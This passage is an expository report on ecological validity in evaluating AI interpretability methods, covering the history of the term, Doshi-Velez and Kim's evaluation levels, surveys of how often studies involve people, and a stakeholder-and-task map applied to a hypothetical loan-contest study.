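# Ecological validity and scope in evaluating interpretability methods

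## What ecological validity means for an interpretability evaluation

An interpretability method produces information about how or why an AI model behaves as it does, which researchers call an explanation. People want explanations for particular purposes. For example, a doctor may want to check a model's diagnosis, and an applicant turned down by a bank's model may want grounds to contest the decision. An evaluation of an interpretability method has ecological validity to the degree that its participants, task, materials, setting and measure represent the use that someone is making a claim about.

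Suppose researchers build a method that highlights the inputs that most influence a model's output. They show patient records to three hundred online workers and ask them to guess whether the model predicted pneumonia. Workers who see the highlights guess right more often than workers who see only the records. The researchers report that their method makes the model understandable, and a company then sells the method to hospitals to help doctors decide when to overrule the model.

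The case is invented, but its parts are ordinary. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) includes guessing a model's output, called forward simulation, among its suggested experiments, and uses doctors making diagnoses as its example of a real application. The worker study may be sound, but the doctor has a different problem. She can already see the model's prediction on her screen and has to decide whether to believe it.

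The highlighting here is a form of feature attribution, which scores each part of an input for its influence on the output. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the input, usually as close to the original as possible, for which the model would have given a different output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) to estimate whether some property of the input can be read from them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites those activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned set, which researchers then try to label. Probes and sparse autoencoders are more often intended for researchers or auditors than for doctors, but the test can differ from the use in the same way.

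### Where the term comes from

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s in a narrower sense. He held that people and animals must infer the important facts about their surroundings from cues that are only fairly reliable. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) illustrates the idea with a judge deciding on bail, who uses a defendant's age, offence and community ties to predict whether the defendant will abscond. The ecological validity of a cue X for a hidden property Y is the correlation between them, r(X, Y), across the situations in an environment. If defendants with weak community ties abscond much more often than others, that cue has high validity. Validity is specific to an environment, so the same cue might have low validity in another district.

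Brunswik used a separate term, representative design, for experiments that sample situations as carefully as psychologists sample people, which he thought they should do. In a 1944 study that Dhami and colleagues describe, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks, stopped her at random moments, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at. The resulting 180 situations were a sample of her actual surroundings, so Brunswik could generalise to those surroundings. The usual alternative was to vary a few factors independently and combine every level of one with every level of another. Brunswik objected that this breaks up the way factors vary together in nature and can produce combinations that do not exist. For example, a set of synthetic patient records built by crossing age, sex and diagnosis would contain some implausible patients.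 In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) called representative design "a formidable task in practice" and expected hybrids of the two designs to become more common.

He complained that his colleagues kept a double standard. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, explains the complaint with studies of how well people judge the character of others. Psychologists would recruit anywhere from fifty to several hundred judges so that they could generalise safely about judges, but often gave them only one person to judge. From that sample of one, they drew conclusions about judging people in general. The pneumonia study has the same imbalance, with three hundred workers and one model. Hammond's own work gives an example of the remedy. According to Science News' *A Maverick Reclaimed*, he asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40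 highways from videotapes taken from a car, and scored their judgments against each road's accident statistics.

Later psychologists gave the term a new meaning, roughly the resemblance of an experiment to real life. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits the change to Martin Orne. Hammond could say only that someone had used the phrase casually about 25 years before he wrote, and that it stuck. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, found authors applying the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories, data and several other things, mostly without defining it.

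Hammond disliked the change for two reasons. The term already had a precise meaning, and the new use confused it with representative design. He found it ironic that people who had ignored representative design were now demanding it under the wrong name. His stronger reason was that calling an experiment close to "the real world", or far from it, means almost nothing until someone specifies the properties of that world. Holleman and colleagues trace the same dispute back to the end of the nineteenth century, when Edward Thorndike studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that opened with a latch. A critic named Mills called the boxes unnatural, and Thorndike replied that Mills had not pointed to any concrete way in which they were unfit for the purpose. The same reply applies to a reviewer who calls an interpretability benchmark "artificial" without explaining how that makes it unfit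 for its purpose.

Hammond has lost the argument over terminology. Kihlstrom considers both uses legitimate, and the entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that ideas evolve and that a new meaning is not in itself a fault. From here on, this report uses the term in its later sense but keeps Hammond's condition that an evaluation is ecologically valid only for a named use, not for the real world in general.

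Brunswik's sense is still useful because an explanation is itself a cue. The doctor uses the highlights to infer whether the model has gone wrong, which she cannot see directly. If a highlight on some irrelevant detail accompanied a model error nine times in ten in the study's records but only six times in ten in the hospital, anyone who learned to rely on that signal would do well in the study and worse in the hospital. Kihlstrom argues more generally that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment.

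### Other kinds of validity

It helps to distinguish between ecological validity, external validity and two other kinds of validity. Writers often treat ecological validity as another word for external validity, or as a part of it.

Internal validity is the soundness of the conclusion that one thing caused another within the study. If the researchers had given highlights to the workers who signed up first and bare records to those who signed up later, the workers with highlights might have guessed better only because they were keener. External validity is the extent to which a causal finding holds beyond the conditions of the study. If workers in another country, using another model, show the same gain from highlights, the finding has more external validity, but it still doesn't cover doctors. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it stands for. A study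 that asks workers how well they understand the model, and reports their answers as understanding, has a problem with construct validity because people can think they understand something when they don't.

Ecological validity is about whether a test was a fair sample of one particular use, whereas external validity is about how far its results generalise. A test still needs the other kinds of validity. Dhami and colleagues note that experimenters sometimes sacrifice external validity to secure internal validity, reasoning that a shaky causal finding is not worth generalising. That reasoning is sound, though limited. A trial on a busy ward with no comparison group would be realistic, but it couldn't show whether the highlights had helped.

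### Five elements of a test

Psychologists who wanted a more precise standard than "real life" divided ecological validity into parts. Holleman and colleagues describe a scheme by Mark Schmuckler with three dimensions: the stimuli, the task or response, and the research context. An interpretability evaluation also needs to consider the participants, because many studies use substitutes for the intended users. It needs to consider the measure separately from the task, because researchers can give doctors the right task and then score the wrong thing. Its materials include a model as well as data, and the model has no counterpart in most psychology. The comparison for the pneumonia case follows.

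| Element | The worker study | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| People | Online workers without medical training | Doctors who treat these patients |
| Task | Guess the model's output | Decide whether to act on an output already in view |
| Materials | One research model and tidy records | The hospital's own model, and records with gaps |
| Setting | A browser window, no time limit, nothing at stake | A ward, a few minutes per patient, a doctor who answers for the result |
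| Measure | Share of outputs guessed correctly | Share of correct diagnoses, and of model errors caught |

The setting includes the wider social surroundings as well as the physical ones. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, use the word "milieu" for both.

No test could match a use in every respect, and it does not have to. Hammond's rule for choosing what to represent is to look for the variables that would produce a critically different result if one ignored them. The colour of the ward's walls is presumably not among them. Time pressure may well be. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer a list of candidates, which they label as hypotheses:

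- whether the user needs the reasons for one decision or the general pattern of the model's behaviour
- which part of the problem nobody has managed to specify fully, and how badly
- how long the user can afford to spend on the explanation
- what the user already knows

On the last of these, they observe that a clinician may group autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions, while a lay reader sees two unrelated items. Experts may also prefer a larger, more sophisticated model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one. If that is right, a test with lay workers could favour the wrong method for doctors, and recruiting more lay workers would not correct that error.

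### The claim matters as much as the test

Urie Bronfenbrenner, a developmental psychologist whom Holleman and colleagues discuss, gave an example that applies well to interpretability evaluations. Young children become more anxious in a strange laboratory room. Whether the room is a good place to study them depends on what the researcher hopes to conclude. It suits a study of how children respond to strange situations, but not a study of how they behave at home.

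The worker study's ecological validity also depends on the claim it is used to support. It is high for the claim that highlights help lay readers predict the outputs of this pneumonia model on records like these, because the participants were lay readers and their task was prediction. But the study is a poor match on every row of the table for the claim that highlights help doctors catch the model's mistakes. The group wrote that the method "makes the model understandable", which doesn't specify a user or a task, so a reader at the company could take it for the broader claim about doctors. The group can fix the mismatch by running a better test or by stating a narrower claim, which takes much less work.

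Some researchers do not want to generalise. Hammond met psychologists who said they only wanted to find out what happens under the conditions needed to test a hypothesis. He thought the argument with them had reached an impasse, and he asked authors and editors to state their position openly. The same request seems fair for interpretability. Someone who wants to learn whether a probe can recover a property from a model's activations does not need to test it in a realistic setting such as a hospital, provided that the paper limits its conclusion to the probe.

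### The three levels of Doshi-Velez and Kim

Doshi-Velez and Kim introduced the most familiar vocabulary for these choices in machine learning. They sorted evaluations into three levels by the people and the task involved. Their guiding rule was that the type of evaluation should match the claim.

In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users perform the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the system's help, and the researcher measures whether they find more errors or make better decisions. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) adds that the doctors' performance needs a reasonable baseline. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a demanding one: how much human-written explanations help with the same task. This level of evaluation takes the most money and effort, because experts' time is expensive and a sound experiment is hard to design. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought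 it the best choice for a researcher with a concrete application in mind, because it directly tests what the system was built to do. They also put experts doing a shortened or partial version of the task at this level, since that saves time and widens the pool of willing participants.

Human-grounded evaluation keeps human participants but simplifies the task. The participants can be lay people, who are cheaper and easier to recruit in large numbers. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say how an input would have to change for the model to give a different output. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended this level for general questions about explanation quality, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure, and for cases where the target users are hard to reach.

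Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property as a proxy for quality and computes it, which avoids the cost of participants and the wait for ethics approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model in question. They also allowed it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. The hard part is choosing the property. One option is sparsity, on the theory that people can more easily follow an explanation with few parts.

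Another is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. Suppose the pneumonia model relies on a code that identifies which scanner took the image, but the method highlights the patient's fever instead. That explanation is short and medically sensible but unfaithful. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, equates functionally grounded evaluation with checking how well the explanation reflects the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition is broader, since it would also include a count of an explanation's parts, which does not measure faithfulness. The survey also warns that a good faithfulness metric can be very hard to construct for explanations that score input features, as in the pneumonia case.

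The three levels are less specific than the five elements. Their short labels ("real humans, real tasks" for the most realistic) specify the people and the task but leave the model, the surroundings and the measure mostly open. A test in which doctors diagnose archived cases in a quiet office, using a model that no hospital uses, could count as application-grounded. The rule about matching claims is also somewhat loose. For a claim about an application, Doshi-Velez and Kim would accept a human experiment with "a closely-related task", and they list as an open problem which features of the real task a simpler one must keep.

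To solve this problem, they proposed a large table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, where each cell measures how well a method served a task. One cell might record how well a shallow decision tree helped doctors in the United States identify pneumonia in patients under thirty. Statistical analysis of the full table could then reveal which tasks resemble one another, and so which results carry over. They conceded that filling the table would be expensive, because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application. In the meantime, they suggested using cheaper human-grounded experiments on simulated tasks to test their guesses about what makes tasks similar. This is reasonable only if the simulations already preserve the features of the real tasks that matter.

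## How interpretability methods are evaluated in practice

Few published papers report results that could fill a cell in the table that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. Most researchers who introduce an interpretability method never test it with people, and those who do often recruit people other than the intended users. Several groups have estimated the share of papers that include any study with people. Their estimates range from under 1% to 22%, and much of the spread comes from differences in how they counted.

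### How many papers include a study with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, produced the lowest estimate of how many papers include a human evaluation. They searched the titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of research papers, for phrases such as "interpretable machine learning" or "explainable AI" (XAI, which many researchers use interchangeably with interpretability), and found 18,254 papers. A second search kept only the 253 that also mentioned something like a "user evaluation" or a "human experiment". Three people scored each of these. They set 16 aside as off topic, judged that 109 had no human evaluation, and counted 128 that did, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

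Suh and colleagues scored papers strictly, giving no credit for comparing explanations with human-made labels or for arguing that a method was explainable by design. The second search is the weak point because it required "human" or "user" shortly before a word like "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", and "study" was not on the list. If an abstract described a user study with forty doctors but used none of the listed phrases, they would have counted the paper as having no human evaluation without opening it. They fairly reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share of papers with human evaluation to only 7%, but an error of that size looks possible.

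In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) collected 617 papers on explainability from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. They give the years as 2023 and 2024, though their results also include ICLR 2025. They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer twenty yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. Of the papers, 77% presented a new method as their main contribution, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% claimed to include a user study.

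To check the language model, the group answered 25 randomly chosen paper-and-question pairs by hand and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The pairs covered twenty different questions, so probably only one or two were about user studies. An error rate of 12% would hardly change the finding that most papers propose new methods, but it is as large as the entire figure for user studies. That figure stayed between 9% and 11% at all six conferences, which makes random error a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a consistent misreading by the model.

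The 0.7% and 11% figures are so far apart mainly because the two studies used different denominators. Suh and colleagues divided by every paper that mentioned explainable AI in its title or abstract, which could include, say, a paper by agronomists who applied a standard attribution method to a crop model and had no new explanation to test. Moshkovitz and colleagues divided by papers mainly about explainability at three selective conferences. They also asked the language model a question about each paper, while Suh and colleagues relied on a phrase in the abstract to decide which papers to read. Even so, 11% of 617 is about 65 papers, half as many as Suh and colleagues found in all of Scopus over a decade, so the 0.7% is best read as a minimum.

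An older count comes closer to measuring ecological validity. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced a method at one of twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22% included a user study, and 23% of those involved domain experts, so about 5% of all the papers, or about sixteen, tested a method with domain experts. A third of the papers had only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few example explanations that looked sensible. Numerical evaluation became slightly more common over the period, but the share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20%.

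| Count | Papers | How the group found human studies | Share with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on explainable AI, in Scopus | Phrases in titles and abstracts, then three readers | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | A language model's answers about each paper | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, extra check | Related papers from CVPR 2025 (computer vision) | The same | 19% |
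| Moshkovitz and colleagues, extra check | Related papers from ACL 2025 (language processing) | The same | 20% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, 2014–2020 | Reviewers read the main text | 22% |

The two figures for 2025 are rough. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe the samples as 79 and 108 papers, but no whole number of papers out of 79 gives the 19.2% they report. Their percentages are consistent with 5 of 26 papers for CVPR and 11 of 56 for ACL.

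The ACL figure is also the closest figure here to a recent count for language models, but Suh and colleagues could easily have missed a paper on sparse autoencoders that doesn't contain the phrase "explainable AI". Other counts of language-model research measure its size and methods. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) reports that the number of interpretability papers doubled with the arrival of large language models, and that explanations in ordinary language became much more common. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) covers 276 preprints with interpretability as a central goal. In 20 of them, the researchers treated the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, as the explanation itself, and in another 81 they used it as one component.

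A low count of human evaluations is not always a fault. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on a model's internals from their criticism if its main goal is scientific understanding. A user study can also be unrealistic and still be counted. For example, a study that asked 300 online workers to guess a pneumonia model's output would count as a human evaluation in every row of the table.

### Who takes part and what they do

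Surveys of user studies give some idea of how realistic the studies are. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) analysed 97 papers with user studies from nine conferences over five years. The largest experiments used lay people, with up to 1,250 participants. Studies with professionals were far smaller, such as one with fourteen medical professionals and another with five radiologists. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) reports an average of 34.5 participants per study in health care, where participants are often experts. Studies that test explanations on the professionals meant to use them therefore tend to have samples that can detect only large effects.

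Researchers often report too little about the participants in their user studies for a reader to tell who they were. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 user studies. More than half did not report what participants knew about the subject matter, and only 34 reported what they knew about AI. Suh and colleagues found 128 papers with a human evaluation, 13 of which did not give the number of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that most researchers recruit non-experts, and that online workers often want to finish quickly because they are doing it for the money.

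The tasks are mostly substitutes for real ones as well, at least when researchers want to test understanding. Rong and colleagues name forward simulation as one of the most prominent of these tasks. Other researchers ask participants which features the model uses, or when it will be wrong. Predicting the model's errors is closest to the doctor's problem.

The comparison group matters as much as the task. Some researchers compare several kinds of explanation without including a group that sees none. Rong and colleagues point out that one explanation will always score highest in such a study, but the study can't show whether it was better than no explanation. Suh and colleagues found a worse version of this problem, in which researchers asked participants to choose between the new method and an alternative with grammatical errors or obvious logical flaws.

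Researchers also choose measures that can make explanations look more effective than they are. According to Rong and colleagues, explanations fairly reliably increase people's sense that they understand a model, but results are mixed when researchers test that understanding. About half of the studies on trust found that explanations increased it. People may say they trust a model and then not follow its suggestions. In one experiment, participants rated their understanding lower after they had to apply it. Rong and colleagues recommend using self-reports and observed behaviour together, which seems like the minimum for any claim about decisions.

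Some evidence suggests that the setting matters too. Colley and colleagues, whose work on automated driving appears in the same survey, found that explanations increased trust in a simulation but not with real-world footage.

Researchers have also not agreed on what to measure in evaluations without human participants. *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 seminar, includes a review by Timo Speith, who found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications. Nauta and colleagues listed twelve properties and found that most researchers who did a numerical evaluation of a new method measured only one or two of them. Those who measured only one often chose agreement with what people already believe, but an unfaithful explanation can also agree with those beliefs.

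### How users of the methods check them

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods on a recent project. They excluded nine others who had used only models simple enough to need no separate explanation. About 71% of the 34 worked in academia and 18% in industry, so the term "practitioners" fits the group only loosely. Respondents could choose several answers to each question.

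Eighteen of the 34 had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and sixteen because it was popular. Ten cited rigorous research behind it. When asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, they answered as follows:

| Check | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
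| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not check, but expected them to be correct because they matched expectations | 14.7% |
| Did not check, and was not sure | 8.8% |

Fifteen people, or 44.1%, said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. The same number struggled to understand the results or explain them to end users. Yet 44.1% said the method had helped significantly with their goals, and another 32.4% said it had helped moderately.

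Moshkovitz and colleagues admit that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. They also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations that they had misunderstood. Reports that a method helped deserve little weight when so many of the people reporting could not tell a good explanation from a bad one. However, the survey doesn't show that the methods failed, and its sample is too small and self-selected to show how common these habits are. The data also don't support the group's claim that practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has proved them relevant to real work, since the published questions did not ask respondents why they had avoided metrics.

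An earlier study found more favourable results, but for a different group of users. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 138 members of the language-processing community and analysed citations among more than 185,000 papers. Researchers outside interpretability often cited interpretability work, and many said they relied on its findings and considered it important for progress. Their use of it has little bearing on whether an explanation helps a doctor or a loan applicant.

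### Whether goals should come before methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field works in the wrong order, with researchers building methods first and only later, if at all, deciding what an explanation is for and how to tell whether it worked. Findings do not accumulate because methods without a stated aim cannot be compared on how well they achieve it. The group's 34 respondents named 40 different methods, and only 11% of the papers in its literature count included a formal definition of interpretability or explainability.

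Moshkovitz and colleagues use counterfactual explanations as an example of a clear goal, because anyone can check whether a small change to the input alters the output. But a correct explanation may still be useless. An applicant who learns that the bank would have approved her loan if she were ten years younger can't act on that information. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the user and the task as well, and to treat the value of a property such as brevity as a hypothesis. Researchers would first show that shorter explanations help particular people with a particular task, and could then use length as a convenient measure for that task. Doshi-Velez and Kim had made a similar suggestion nine years earlier. Moshkovitz and colleagues think such calls have failed because researchers still treat goals, tests and uses separately. They also want reviewers to give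 credit for defining a problem or designing an evaluation, so that researchers can publish without proposing a new method.

They are not asking anyone to stop developing methods, and they answer three objections. One is that many current methods are broken, so it would be better to discard them and explore than to build theory on them. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and tests for future methods, which needn't involve theorems about existing ones. Another objection is that quick experiments help people now, while foundations could take years. They reply that sound principles will produce larger and more lasting gains. That may be true, but they offer no evidence for it, and someone who has to fix a faulty model this month could reasonably disagree.

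The most interesting objection is that deep learning had working methods before it had a theory to explain them. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning researchers could see their progress because predictions improved on shared benchmarks. They argue that interpretability researchers have no comparable way to measure progress, so more methods will probably add to the confusion. This is their best reply, but it supports only part of their case. Deep learning managed without a settled theory because it had good tests, which suggests that interpretability needs good tests more urgently than formal definitions.

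One open problem the group lists is what the explainability equivalent of ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark, would be. Elsewhere it declines to recommend a single universal benchmark, because tasks and users vary too much between domains. If that is right, the field needs many tests and has to work out which users and tasks they should cover.

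## The case for mapping stakeholders, goals and tasks first

Before designing a study, researchers can decide which users and tasks to test by listing the stakeholders (anyone who builds, uses or checks the system, or whose life it affects), writing down what each wants to achieve, and breaking those goals into tasks that a person could carry out in a study. Suresh and colleagues drew a detailed map of stakeholders, goals and tasks in this way, and argued that it could help researchers design evaluations with better ecological validity and a more appropriate scope.

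### Sorting people by role or by expertise

Many earlier maps sorted people by role. Tomsett and colleagues, in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), argued that researchers should ask to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is interpretable. They listed six roles. Creators build the model, operators work with it, executors use its output to make decisions, and examiners audit it. Decision subjects are the people those decisions affect, and data subjects are the people whose data trained the model.

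Two later groups interviewed people in industry. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, divided stakeholders into model builders, model breakers and model consumers. Model breakers, who include domain experts, product managers and auditors, look for faults in what the builders made. Bhatt and colleagues, whose interviews Suresh and colleagues cite, divided stakeholders into executives, engineers, end users and others. They also found that many organisations said they wanted to give users insight into their models, but that only the developers used the explanations.

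Other researchers sorted people by expertise. Hohman and colleagues used a scale from model developers to model users to non-experts. Mohseni and colleagues divided people into AI novices, AI experts, and data experts, who know the subject matter.

Both kinds of scheme assign needs by label. In one, novices need teaching tools and experts need debugging tools. In the other, builders want detail about single cases and consumers want grounds for confidence. Suresh and colleagues object that labels and needs vary separately. An auditor may want to examine single cases as closely as a developer does, while knowing much less about machine learning. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" and "executors" of a diagnostic model, since the doctor decides what to prescribe and the patient decides whether to accept it. Yet they would presumably need different explanations, because only the doctor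 has a medical education.

Conversely, people in very different roles sometimes share a need. Almost everyone involved wants to know how far to trust the model. Most schemes assign debugging to developers, but patients and activists bear the consequences of errors and may therefore notice ones that developers miss.

Another problem with a scale from novice to expert is that it measures mostly book learning. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews with medical practitioners who asked for an "AI primer" and would have ranked near the bottom of a scale of AI expertise. But these practitioners already had relevant experience from other clinical technology. They understood that the AI's output would not be perfect, and they could suggest cases on which to test it.

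Some of this criticism is too broad. Suresh and colleagues say that these schemes depict roles as fairly static, although they acknowledge that most let one person hold several roles. The criticism fits Hong and colleagues' work poorly, because they found that practitioners' needs also depend on the stage of the project and that people in different roles negotiate what interpretability should mean.

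### What people know

Suresh and colleagues replaced the single scale of expertise with a grid. Its columns are three kinds of knowledge adapted from earlier research on expertise. Formal knowledge consists of theories that people learn from textbooks and long study. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theories and use tools, which people pick up through demonstration and practice. Personal knowledge comes from a person's own experience, including memories and values, and is hard to write down.

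The rows are three contexts in which someone can have such knowledge: machine learning, the data domain (the subject of the model's data, such as medicine) and the milieu (the physical and social surroundings). The examples in each cell are from Suresh and colleagues. The numbers show how many of the 58 papers they reviewed on interpretability and its users described people with that kind of knowledge.

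| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of models and training (15) | Familiarity with toolkits and ready-made models (23) | Tricks of the trade (2) |
| Data domain | Theories of the field, such as symptoms and treatments (19) | Experience with related technology, such as medical devices (17) | Memories of similar events (12) |
| Milieu | Theories of society, such as how mass incarceration works (4) | Familiarity with everyday systems such as virtual assistants (10) | Lived experience, values and attitudes (13) |

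One person usually occupies several cells of the grid. The doctor has all three kinds of knowledge in the data domain. Her patient has personal knowledge of that domain, from living with the illness, and some knowledge of the milieu. The grid therefore distinguishes two people whom the label "consumer" groups together.

Suresh and colleagues illustrate the milieu, the most unusual row, with a model that evaluates loan applications. An explanation could describe the parts of the model that led to a refusal, or how the training data was distributed and how that might bias the output. They would consider either explanation incomplete if it left out why the data looks that way. Possible reasons include redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, often on racial lines, and the difficulty former prisoners have in finding work.

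### What people want to do

The other half of the map has three levels. The top level contains two long-term goals, understanding the model and building trust in it. Suresh and colleagues do not expect anyone to achieve these directly or through any single method. People come to understand a model through repeated use, and they may trust it partly because a regulator does.

Below the goals are seven objectives, which people can pursue in the shorter term. At the bottom are five tasks:

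- assess the reliability of one prediction
- detect mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour
- find out what information the model uses
- find out how different factors influence the output
- learn the model's strengths and limitations

The next table lists the objectives, how many of the 58 papers mentioned each, and the tasks that Suresh and colleagues suggest for pursuing it. They offer these links between objectives and tasks as examples and expect the list to grow.

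| Objective | Papers | Tasks that serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Debug or improve the model | 21 | Detect bad behaviour; learn strengths and limitations; assess reliability |
| Comply with standards or regulations | 17 | Detect bad behaviour; find out how factors influence the output |
| Decide how to act on the output | 13 | Assess reliability; detect bad behaviour; learn strengths and limitations |
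| Justify actions that the output influenced | 21 | Find out what information the model uses |
| Understand how one's data is being used | 6 | Find out what information the model uses |
| Learn about the domain | 10 | Find out how factors influence the output |
| Contest a decision | 7 | Detect bad behaviour; assess reliability |

The same task can serve several objectives, and an objective can require more than one task. For example, someone who wants to improve a model might check the reliability of many single predictions to learn where the model is weak. This suggests that one good experiment on detecting bad behaviour could inform both developers who fix models and people who contest decisions. But Suresh and colleagues add that the kind of bad behaviour that matters, and the best way to display it, may depend on the objective and on what the person knows. When two objectives share a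 task, a result for one might therefore carry over to the other, but someone still has to check that it does.

The map includes tasks but not the explanation methods used to carry them out. Detecting discrimination, for example, is a task, and a counterfactual explanation is one way to do it. This separation lets researchers compare several methods on a task they didn't choose to suit a particular method.

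### What the 58 papers left out

Suresh and colleagues used their review to check that the map could describe existing research. At least two of them coded each paper, and they resolved disagreements by discussion. Every cell, goal, objective and task appeared in more than one paper.

They also found that only seven papers discussed contesting a decision and only six discussed understanding how one's data is being used. Most of these papers argued on legal grounds that people have such needs but did not build anything to meet them. Only four papers mentioned people with formal knowledge of the milieu, such as ethicists, who may best understand what a system does once it is in use.

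Tasks also have low counts, with 35 mentions across the five tasks compared with 95 across the seven objectives (a paper can mention several). Only five papers mention assessing the reliability of one prediction, which is what the doctor has to do. So even researchers who write about users often name a purpose without naming a task that a study could measure.

Suresh and colleagues left out papers that introduced a technique without discussing its users, so these numbers are weak evidence about interpretability research as a whole, where attention to users is probably rarer. The set apparently included the papers they had built the map from, along with others, which makes the good fit less impressive. A low count also does not prove neglect by itself. Whether seven papers on contesting decisions is too few depends on how many people want to contest decisions and how much an explanation could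 help them.

### From the map to a test

Suresh and colleagues suggest that researchers rarely test methods with domain experts doing real work partly because such studies are hard to design. Researchers have little guidance on whom to recruit, and it is hard to find a task that is fair to every method being compared. Even after a successful study, it can be unclear how far the result generalises. A map of stakeholders, goals and tasks is meant to help with all three problems.

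The researcher starts with recruitment, working out which cells of the grid the intended users occupy and then looking for participants who occupy the same ones. If she can't recruit enough doctors to test a diagnostic tool, residents or medical students might do, because they share the doctors' formal knowledge of medicine. For explanations of loan decisions, the relevant cell is personal knowledge of the milieu, so a study may not be ecologically valid if its participants have had no experience like the applicants'.

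In the medical example, students share one of the doctor's cells in the grid, but they have used fewer clinical tools and seen far fewer patients. If doctors catch a model's mistakes mainly by remembering similar cases, students are poor substitutes. The grid makes it easy to see which knowledge is missing, so a researcher can report it. Its main weakness is that it can't show whether the missing knowledge would change the result, which only an experiment with both groups could settle.

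The researcher then chooses which level of the map to test. To compare similar methods, such as several techniques that highlight influential inputs, Suresh and colleagues recommend the level of tasks. People can perform tasks directly and researchers can measure the results, so tasks suit controlled experiments in which each group of participants sees a different method. For a larger system with many functions, Suresh and colleagues recommend the level of objectives, because people will use the system in different ways and orders, which would make a fixed task artificial. They expect researchers to learn more at this level from observation and conversation.

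The division is sensible but somewhat too neat, because objectives can also have countable outcomes. If the objective is to contest decisions, a researcher can count successful appeals.

### An illustration: contesting a refused loan

A hypothetical lender uses a model to decide on loan applications. A research group designs a notice that lists the three entries in an applicant's record that counted most against her. The group claims that the notice helps refused applicants contest wrong refusals. It counts a refusal as wrong if correcting a false entry in the record, such as a repaid debt listed as unpaid, would have led to an approval.

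| Step | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | The notice helps refused applicants contest wrong refusals |
| Objective | Contest a decision |
| Task | Detect a mistaken refusal |
| Knowledge | Personal knowledge of one's own finances and of dealing with lenders, with no training in credit or machine learning |
| Permitted substitutes | People whom some other lender has refused in the past two years |
| Materials | The lender's own model, its usual letter, and files that each contain one false entry |
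| Measure | Share of participants who judge correctly whether the false entry caused the refusal |
| Comparison | The usual letter alone, against the usual letter plus the notice |

The grid rules out some convenient substitute participants. Bank employees know too much about credit. Students may never have applied for a loan, nor may some online workers unless the group screens them. People whom another lender has refused seem acceptable, since they have experienced a refusal and had to deal with a lender about it.

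However, a real applicant recognises the false debt because she remembers paying it. Participants have no such memory, so the group can only give them a folder of bank statements and ask them to imagine that the finances are theirs. It could come closer by asking volunteers for their own credit records and adding one invented entry to each, but that would be slower and raise privacy problems.

Each file needs a known right answer. For half of the files, the group can take records that the model approves, insert a false debt, and keep those that the model then refuses. These are the wrong refusals. For the other half, it takes records that the model refuses anyway and inserts a false debt of the same kind. A participant in either condition can find the false entry by comparing the record with the bank statements, but she can't easily tell from the usual letter whether the entry changed the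 decision.

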